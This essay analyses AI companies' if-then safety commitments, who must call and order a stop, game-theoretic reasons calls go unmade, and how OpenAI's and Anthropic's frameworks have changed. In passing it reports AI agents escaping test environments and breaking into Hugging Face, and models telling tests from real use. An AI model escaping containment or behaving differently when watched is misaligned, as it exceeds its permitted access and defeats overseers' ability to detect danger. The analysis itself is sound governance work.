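# If-then AI safety commitments and the people who must invoke them against their colleagues

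## What an if-then commitment is and who has to invoke it

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a stated condition holds, a stated safeguard or stop must follow. Companies that build the most capable AI models make such promises about dangers future models may pose, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there.

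The condition is called the trigger, or tripwire. Most triggers in AI are capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do rather than on whether it has caused harm. A company's safety framework is the published policy that sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision rules. Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is that people who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same promise. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later, or not at all, are committing to little more than running tests.

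A trigger has no effect until people act on it. The caller is the person who says a model has met the condition. The decider is the person or body with the power to order the stop. Both may have to act against colleagues who want to go ahead.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, formulated an early version of the if-then commitment in early 2023, according to its policy director, Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Anthropic published the first company policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more joined later. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least twelve companies with a framework, more than double the number at the start of 2025. Nine of those twelve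 frameworks contain conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to write and publish such frameworks.

### A biological-weapons trigger, worked through

Few people have the skill to make a biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that skill to anyone who wanted to make such a weapon. Karnofsky's main example is based on this danger and has all the parts of a complete commitment.

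He set the trigger at the point where a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

The ideal test, which nobody can run, would recruit people of this kind, give some of them the model, and see how many succeed in making the weapon. A laboratory can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, but this takes a lot of time and money. Researchers can also have a human expert advise novices over chat in place of the model, learn where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model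 questions about biology. A model that does badly is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model would be one.

If the model has the capability, the developer may offer the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The first safeguard depends on the second, because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

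If the developer cannot provide these protections, it must not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky noted that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the trigger. To leave such a buffer, Anthropic planned in its first policy to test its models each time effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for a safety margin of sixfold growth, so that the next test would come before the margin ran out.

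### From a dangerous capability to a stop

Five steps lie between the capability and the stop: measuring, interpreting, calling, deciding and enforcing.

The company's own evaluation staff usually do the measuring, sometimes with outside testers such as METR or the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They have to work hard to draw out a model's best performance, since a poor prompt or a missing tool can hide a capability. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

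The same staff, with specialists in biology or computer security, then interpret the scores. Painter distinguished between exploring what a model does on an assortment of tasks and giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails, which puts an upper limit on its ability. Only the upper limit supports a claim that the model is below the threshold, and Painter warned that company reports easily end up being exploratory instead.

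Calling a commitment means telling whoever decides that the trigger has been met, or that nobody can rule it out any longer. The caller may be the head of an evaluation team, a safety committee, or an employee who has read the results and disagrees with the official reading. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the formal caller is the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that recommends the safeguards a model needs. It can advise a stop but cannot order one, because OpenAI's leadership decides whether to approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

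The people who run the computing clusters, guard the weights and manage the launch must enforce the commitment by pausing jobs, withdrawing permissions and holding back the product. Someone then has to check that they did. Under a voluntary framework, all five steps can take place inside one company. The main alternative is an outside holder, a caller or decider who does not work for the organisation that would have to stop. Karnofsky thought that if-then commitments would in the long run depend on qualified outside auditors and regulation. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standard audits.

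### Acting on doubt

Test results have turned out to be harder to interpret than the early policies assumed. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years under its own policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial ended.

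A framework therefore needs a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability. It can require safeguards only once tests show that the model has the capability, or it can adopt a rule-out standard, which requires safeguards unless the developer can rule the danger out. If the framework waits for proof, the person calling for safeguards must demonstrate the danger to colleagues who would rather not find it. Under a rule-out standard, that person only needs to show that the existing evidence no longer rules out the danger, and those who want to proceed must supply more.

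Developers have already used the rule-out standard. Bengio and colleagues recorded that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, and tightened the controls on its internal work. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. If the rule had required this finding first, the controls would have started 25 days later.

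Stopping can be justified before a developer is certain that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits that a delay postpones. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *D* the average damage a stop would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the stop. Stopping is worthwhile when *pD* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*D*. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and *D* is $10 billion (both figures are invented). Stopping is then worthwhile once *p* passes 5 percent. A developer that waited for near-certainty would still go ahead at 50 percent, where the expected damage is ten times the cost of the delay.

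The weak point is *D*, which nobody can measure for models that do not yet exist. The standard is also impossible to meet if taken literally. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous capability, and a company that demanded complete assurance would never release anything. He proposed naming in advance the hardest test that evaluators could practically run, which he called a limit eval. One such test is whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model fails, the developer has reassurance. If it passes, no practical test remains that could clear it, and the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

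### Four kinds of stop

"Stopping" can mean withholding a release, restricting access, halting internal use or halting training. These steps differ greatly in what they prevent and what the developer gives up by taking them.

Withholding a release keeps the model from the public while staff go on using and improving it. Restricting access is milder, since the company still releases the product but gives only approved users access to its dangerous abilities. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

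Neither measure addresses dangers that arise inside the company. In the three weeks before the August announcement, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environments at least three times and once broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, and Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Still, the break-in showed that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company. Halting internal use addresses that risk, and OpenAI partly did this when it paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements.

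Halting training goes furthest, because it also keeps the capability from growing. Under its framework, Meta does not release a model at "high" risk, and it stops development of a model at "critical" risk if it cannot make the model safe. Some frameworks also consider deleting the weights. A developer can also slow training without ending it. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in August 2026.

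### What a call costs

Karnofsky reserved if-then commitments for dangers that are hard to guard against. If a fix is quick and easy, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without a trigger. Invoking a well-chosen trigger will therefore usually impose a heavy burden, much of it on people the caller works with.

A stop can leave months of colleagues' work idle while another company publishes first. Colleagues may lose credit for a result, and those who hold shares in the company have their own money at stake. People outside the staff can have such interests too. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Painter observed that leaders easily come to see the team that advances capabilities as the "lifeblood" of the organisation and safety work as a pleasant extra. An if-then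 commitment can make everyone else wait for that safety work. One small developer told Painter that meeting the security requirements might take its entire team of 30 people off research.

Investors lose revenue for as long as the product stays off the market, and may lose part of the company's valuation if a rival takes the lead. Partners who have planned products around the model must move launch dates and renegotiate contracts. Some costs continue after work resumes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring carries a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

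These consequences can discourage a whole company from declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version had given it an incentive not to make that declaration, which would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, noted that this could give a misleading picture of the risk.

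### When the caller may be wrong

Colleagues who resist a call to invoke a commitment may be sincere and well informed. A high score can come from a model that has memorised similar problems and would fail on new ones. Companies also reasonably ask whether a model helps a would-be attacker any more than an internet search does. Even experts with laboratory data have failed to settle whether some models are dangerous, so a caller who feels certain may be overconfident. A mistaken stop also does harm by delaying useful applications. In the case of Astra, OpenAI hoped that a model able to find security flaws would help defenders fix them before attackers could exploit them.

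Other colleagues accept that the model is dangerous and still oppose the stop. Anthropic has argued that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. This is an objection to the promise itself, and a company can address it when writing the promise, before anyone has a launch to defend. METR suggested an escape clause, quoted by Karnofsky, that would let a developer continue past its trigger if it had strong reason to think that others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own development was no longer safe, so someone would have to decide to invoke even the exception.

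## Theory: why the person who sees the trigger may not call it

An if-then commitment can fail even when the people who wrote it were sincere and the staff who see the trigger want to stop. Economists and social psychologists have studied three ways this can happen. The person who decides whether to keep the promise may no longer think it sensible once keeping it requires a sacrifice. Each person who sees the trigger may wait for someone else to say it has been met. People with doubts may take their colleagues' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

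### A sincere promise that looks wrong later

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the money, and everyone can foresee this. So unless a law forbids it, people build the houses and the government then builds the levees.

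In the formal version, people make a choice *x* in the first period, based partly on the policy *π* that they expect in the second. The best plan takes account of how *π* influences *x*. By the second period *x* is fixed, so a government that is free to choose again ignores this influence and picks a different *π*. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the policymaker need not be short-sighted, stupid or evil. At each point the government does what is best in the circumstances, yet the overall result is worse than if a rule had bound it.

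Contracts and launch plans can have the same effect as the houses. Investors and partners who expect an AI company to go ahead will sign agreements and announce dates, which raise the cost of stopping. In the previous section's invented example, stopping cost $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage, so it was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 5 percent. If new contracts raise the cost to $2 billion, the probability must be above 20 percent. The company's leaders can then honestly conclude that they should not keep their promise.

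In the flood-plain example the government wants the same thing throughout, but Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, looked at people whose preferences change by the time they have to act. He began with a film of *Moby Dick* in which Ahab begs not to be burnt as the blacksmith comes to cauterise the stump of his leg. Three sailors hold him down anyway, and he shows no resentment afterwards. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discussed the traditional view that people bind themselves in a cold moment to prevent decisions they would make in a hot one. The last days before a launch could well be a hot moment.

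A caller is in a similar position to the sailors. Schelling asked whether people who have promised to restrain someone may still do so after he releases them from the promise. He thought that in familiar cases, such as a drunk friend who wants his car keys back, we usually feel bound to the earlier, sober self, who will want an explanation in the morning. Employees have less to guide them, since their leaders may have changed the framework because the evidence improved or because a rival has released something comparable. After a stop, nobody may ever find out whether the AI model would have done harm, so the caller may never get the thanks a sober friend would give.

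In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) raises the same question about Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Wax in their ears kept Homer's crew from being tempted themselves, but employees who own shares in the company are exposed to the same temptation as the people they are supposed to restrain.

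A promise that nobody can ever alter would also be a mistake, because some changes of mind are justified. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this trade-off for people who expect both to learn something useful later and to be tempted to overspend. The best arrangement in its model always includes a minimum level of savings. A safety framework could likewise fix a minimum set of safeguards that nobody may waive, while leaving staff free to choose the tests and add protections.

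Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for any deviation to be obvious, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years. Two years is a long time in AI, but even a three-month delay would prevent a company from rewriting a threshold in the week its model crosses it. Such rules still depend on someone noticing a breach and objecting to it. Lohmann, writing about monetary institutions, observed that some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or don't matter enough to anyone to provoke a protest. If only a company's own evaluators can see that a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders cannot react until an evaluator reports it.

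Time inconsistency mainly explains why a decider might refuse a call. Because it treats the company as having a single set of aims, it explains little about employees who disagree with each other or keep quiet.

### Waiting for someone else to call

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) described a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everybody, but anyone who volunteers loses something. The game fits a safety call quite well. Suppose that *N* employees all know that an AI model has crossed a threshold. A stop is worth *b* to each of them, and anyone who calls for one loses *c*, perhaps in goodwill or chances of promotion. If at least one person calls, the decider orders a stop with probability *s*. Each employee decides whether to call without knowing what the others will do.

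A lone witness calls if *sb* is greater than *c*. With several witnesses, let *q* be the probability that any one of them stays silent. An employee who calls can expect *sb* − *c*. One who stays silent pays nothing, but gets a stop only if at least one of the other *N* − 1 calls, so silence is worth *sb*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). If calling were the better choice, everyone would call, and each would then do better by leaving it to the rest. If silence were better, nobody would call, and each would then do better by speaking up. When everyone behaves alike, the game therefore settles where the two are worth the same:

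*q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/(*sb*)

Each witness stays silent with probability *q* = (*c*/*sb*)^(1/(*N*−1)), which is the formula in Diekmann (1993) with a chance of failure added. The probability that all *N* stay silent is then

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*sb*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

The table shows the results when calling costs a fifth of what a stop is worth to each witness (*c*/*b* = 0.2).

| Witnesses | Chance that a call succeeds | Each witness calls | Nobody calls | The company stops |
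|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80% | 4% | 96% |
| 10 | 100% | 16% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 36% | 32% |

Complete silence is more likely when there are more witnesses because each has more people to rely on. For any one witness, the chance that all the others stay silent is *c*/(*sb*), or 20 percent in the first two rows, regardless of the group's size. Complete silence also requires that this witness say nothing, which is much more likely in a group of ten than in a pair.

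A low chance of success has a different effect, because the caller bears *c* whether or not the company stops, while the expected benefit shrinks as *s* falls. Once *s* is below *c*/*b*, here 20 percent, nobody calls. A decider with a reputation for overruling safety staff may therefore receive no calls and could mistake the silence for agreement.

These figures assume that the decider is either open to persuasion or not, so a second call adds nothing to the first. If each call instead has an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding, the 36 percent in the last row becomes the chance that no call succeeds. The chance that nobody calls falls to about 12 percent, because calling is worthwhile even if someone else does.

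Experiments support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer, but in the experiment this happened less often. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, ran a laboratory game in which one player kept losing money until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders helped immediately. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer still. Even so, victims in larger groups received help sooner and more often.

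Campos-Mercade attributed this to differences between people. About 30 percent of his subjects never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. His companion paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), worked out the consequences, with whistleblowing as one of its examples. Suppose only one employee in ten cares enough to accept the personal sacrifice of making a call that is sure to succeed. A lone witness then calls 10 percent of the time, while a group of ten produces a call 65 percent of the time, because the few willing people know they cannot rely on the rest. If 95 percent of employees are willing, a lone witness calls 95 percent of the time and the group only 83 percent. Across 80 earlier studies of people in need, Campos-Mercade found that help was more likely from a lone bystander in 32 and from a group in 48.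 Help tended to be more likely from a lone bystander where more than about 80 percent of people would help when alone.

The game also has solutions in which exactly one person volunteers and everybody else relies on that person, but Diekmann noted that players usually cannot reach these solutions without coordination. A safety framework can coordinate employees by naming the caller. This works well if the caller is almost certain to speak, but a caller with a lot to lose may stay silent while everyone else relies on them. Since many employees may be unwilling to risk retaliation, it seems safer to name one caller and let everyone else call too.

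*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that even when people volunteer anonymously and only one of them has to act, inaction becomes more likely as the group grows. An anonymous reporting line may reduce the harm to the caller, but it doesn't stop people from leaving the call to others. Acting together may help more. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) assumed that the harm to each volunteer falls exponentially as others join, as it might if a company found ten objectors harder to punish than one. Suppose a lone caller loses the equivalent of 20 percent of the benefit, two callers lose 4 percent each, and three lose 0.8 percent each. With ten witnesses and a call that is sure to succeed, the chance that nobody calls then drops from 17 percent to about 0.1 percent.

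### Reading other people's calm

So far we have assumed that every witness knows the AI model crossed the threshold. Real test results are often ambiguous, so an evaluator can reasonably care how her colleagues interpret them. But she usually sees only what they do, not what they privately think.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead sensible people to ignore their own evidence. For example, reviewers might declare in turn whether a model is safe or dangerous. Both are equally likely at the outset, and each reviewer's private impression is right 70 percent of the time. The first reviewer goes by her own impression, so the second can infer it from her answer. If his own impression agrees, he gives the same answer, and if it differs, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.

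If both have answered "safe", the third reviewer should answer "safe" even if her own impression is that the model is dangerous, because the two earlier answers outweigh it. The fourth reviewer then learns nothing from her answer about what she saw, so he and everyone after him are in the same position. This is an informational cascade. By the paper's formula, a long line of reviewers facing a dangerous model will settle on "safe" about 25 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the 30 percent for a single reviewer. If nine reviewers wrote down their impressions separately and took the majority view, they would be wrong only about 10 percent of the time.

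A cascade is easy to break because it is based on little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a small amount of new public information can reverse it, so a caller who circulates one clear test result may change many minds at once. They contrasted cascades with conformity that people enforce by punishing deviants, which small shocks do not disturb. More evidence should therefore help if employees are quiet because they believe the model is safe, but it may change very little if they fear retaliation.

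The theory unrealistically assumes that reviewers answer in a fixed order, give their honest view and never discuss their reasons. Colleagues who share their raw results can escape the cascade, because contrary evidence accumulates until it changes the group's answer. But someone who nods in a launch meeting may just want to launch, and the others may mistake the nod for a technical judgment.

Pluralistic ignorance is a related problem that can arise even when people don't decide one after another. When a situation is ambiguous, people look at how others react to find out whether anything is wrong. Everyone may be worried but look calm while checking the others, so each concludes that there is no need to act. The doubters sincerely change their minds, unlike people in conformity experiments who go along with a group they believe is mistaken.

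An evaluator can take her colleagues' silence as a sign that a model is safe even when it is very weak evidence. Suppose she thinks it 50 percent likely that the model has crossed a threshold, and nine colleagues who have seen the same results say nothing. If she assumes that each would have spoken up half the time had the danger been real, her estimate should fall to about 0.2 percent. But in the volunteer's dilemma with ten witnesses, each speaks up only 16 percent of the time even when all of them are sure of the danger. On that assumption, her estimate should fall only to about 17 percent, because silence is weaker evidence when people have other reasons to hold back.

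### From a danger to a stop

A stop requires several things to go right in succession. Suppose that tests detect a dangerous capability 90 percent of the time, that someone then makes the call 60 percent of the time, and that the decider then orders a stop 50 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The chance of a stop is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, or 27 percent.

Perfect tests would raise this only to 30 percent. If the tests stayed as they were and the decider acted on 90 percent of calls, it would rise to 49 percent. The gain would probably be larger than that, because people are more willing to call when they expect the decider to listen. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten witnesses, when a call's chance of success rises from 50 to 90 percent, the chance that someone calls rises from 64 to 81 percent.

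The burden of proof also matters. Suppose an evaluator has weighed all the evidence and believes there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Under a rule-out standard that tolerates a 5 percent chance, the safeguards apply, and her colleagues would need new evidence about 8 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous to lift them. If the rule instead requires 95 percent certainty that the model has crossed the threshold, she has nothing to invoke, and would need new evidence about 44 times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe.

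## Policy texts: who may stop a model, and how the rules have changed

The wording of a company's framework determines whether an evaluator has anything to invoke and whom she has to persuade. The chief executive makes the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but shares it with a second officer at Anthropic. The companies differ more in what must happen once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework has a rule that can halt development, while Anthropic made a general promise to pause in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

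### OpenAI's two thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). All of them concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

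A High model significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, for example, it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of other companies' chatbots does not make the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI may keep developing a High model under suitable security, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it internally on a large scale. In self-improvement, however, a High rating requires only security controls.

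A Critical model creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". It might help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

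The halt thus lasts until OpenAI has written a standard, and version 2 did not include one. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any. By August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If an employee invokes this rule, the company can lift the halt by specifying safeguards that the employee considers too weak.

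Some of the triggers would also be slow to go off. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months", so the acceleration would have lasted months before this sign appeared. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, but this is harder to measure than elapsed time.

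OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but its Safety Advisory Group judges from all the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group can also order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Before recommending a release, it must be confident that the safeguards are sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that for misuse it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A person invoking the commitment therefore has no number to cite to colleagues who think the safeguards are good enough.

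Other parts of OpenAI's policy help someone who wants to invoke it as a precaution. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since attackers may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

In Version 2, OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its actual work, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger. It gave less priority to safety drills, preferring to test its safeguards continuously. Continuous testing can find weak safeguards, but it doesn't give anyone practice in ordering a stop.

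### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, the leadership that decides on safety recommendations also chooses the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which makes them. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Members serve for a year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group must try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

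The only check above the chief executive is the board of directors, which can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, but the framework does not require leadership to send it recommendations that leadership has rejected. Other employees see little of the process, but they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which would let them discover if leadership had ignored the group.

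Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives much of this work to one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives reports of breaches. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which describes the company's models, their safeguards and the remaining danger. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

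The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel to which the board is ultimately accountable, learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review and to approve or reject the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment in public. Their comments can embarrass the company but may come after the chief executive and the officer have decided, and the reviewers have no power to stop a model.

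| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | Evaluation staff, with outside testers if OpenAI sees a need for deeper tests | Internal experts, who also draft the Risk Report |
| Who makes the formal call | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, on the experts' draft |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
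| Who can veto | The board "may reverse a decision" | Board and trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals' models |
| What happens on disagreement | Leadership can overrule or bypass the group | No procedure if the two deciders disagree; the board and trust see colleagues' criticisms |
| What lets the company out | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No duty to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant rivals are demonstrably careful |
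| Who changes the rules | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the two deciders and in consultation with the trust |

Anthropic has the stronger rule on amendments, since its chief executive cannot rewrite the policy without the board. At OpenAI, the person the framework constrains can approve a change to it, though the board can intervene. Neither company requires a waiting period. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change a threshold shortly before applying it. Kydland and Prescott recommended a delay before new rules take effect, which would prevent this.

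### How Anthropic's pause clause changed

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In remarks for the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described the policy as a formal directive of its board and recommended that missed safety deadlines directly affect a company's ability to train and deploy models.

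The procedures came in numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic placed its 2023 models at level 2. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. The threshold for the second criterion was a 50 percent success rate on a published list of tasks. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model, so that it would always know what to look for next.

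Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced several fixed rules with judgment. According to the policy's changelog, passing the replication test would now lead to further tests and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin between tests, saying evaluators could not yet estimate it reliably, and raised the amount of model improvement allowed between full assessments from three months' worth to six. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic prompting techniques that might have drawn out more capability. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

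The same revision placed a heavier burden of proof on the company, which now needed an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out this rule-out standard, stating that if the company cannot make that case, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." But a pause was no longer the only response to a missed deadline. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels.

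In the spring of 2025, Anthropic twice removed obligations shortly before they would have applied. On March 31, it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. On May 14, it narrowed the range of attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended this to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Later that month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

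Anthropic called the May change a minor revision. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have unguarded access, which they would more probably get by tricking the released model than by theft. This is a reasonable argument about where the greater risk lies, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everybody unguarded access. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it had to comply, so it cannot easily show that it did so for technical reasons alone.

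Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, withdrew the general promise to pause. It separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that could take over most AI research. Anthropic recommended that developers of such AI protect their models to roughly the second-highest of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, and prevent even their own chief executives from misusing them. Anthropic itself planned to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of AI development, test its models systematically and publish the results.

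Some duties to delay remain in an appendix, but they apply only to models that cross this research-automation threshold, so crossing a biological-weapons threshold alone does not trigger them. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

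In 2025, uncertainty about a model's capabilities triggered safeguards, but under the appendix, uncertainty about what competitors are doing removes the obligation to delay. Anthropic acknowledged that in many cases it would not have enough information to know what competitors are doing. To invoke the rule, a caller would first have to establish facts about other companies' secret projects.

Anthropic then updated the policy four times by July 2026. The April 2 update stated explicitly that Anthropic could still pause when no rule required it, and the company now promises in the policy that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Someone who calls for a pause may therefore persuade the company, but she has no right to a particular response. Anthropic still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current on December 2.

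The thresholds also kept changing. Version 3.0 set the research-automation trigger at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified the former. In July it added that the trigger would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. An evaluator could therefore be right that AI had transformed the company's research and still have no grounds to invoke the trigger. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

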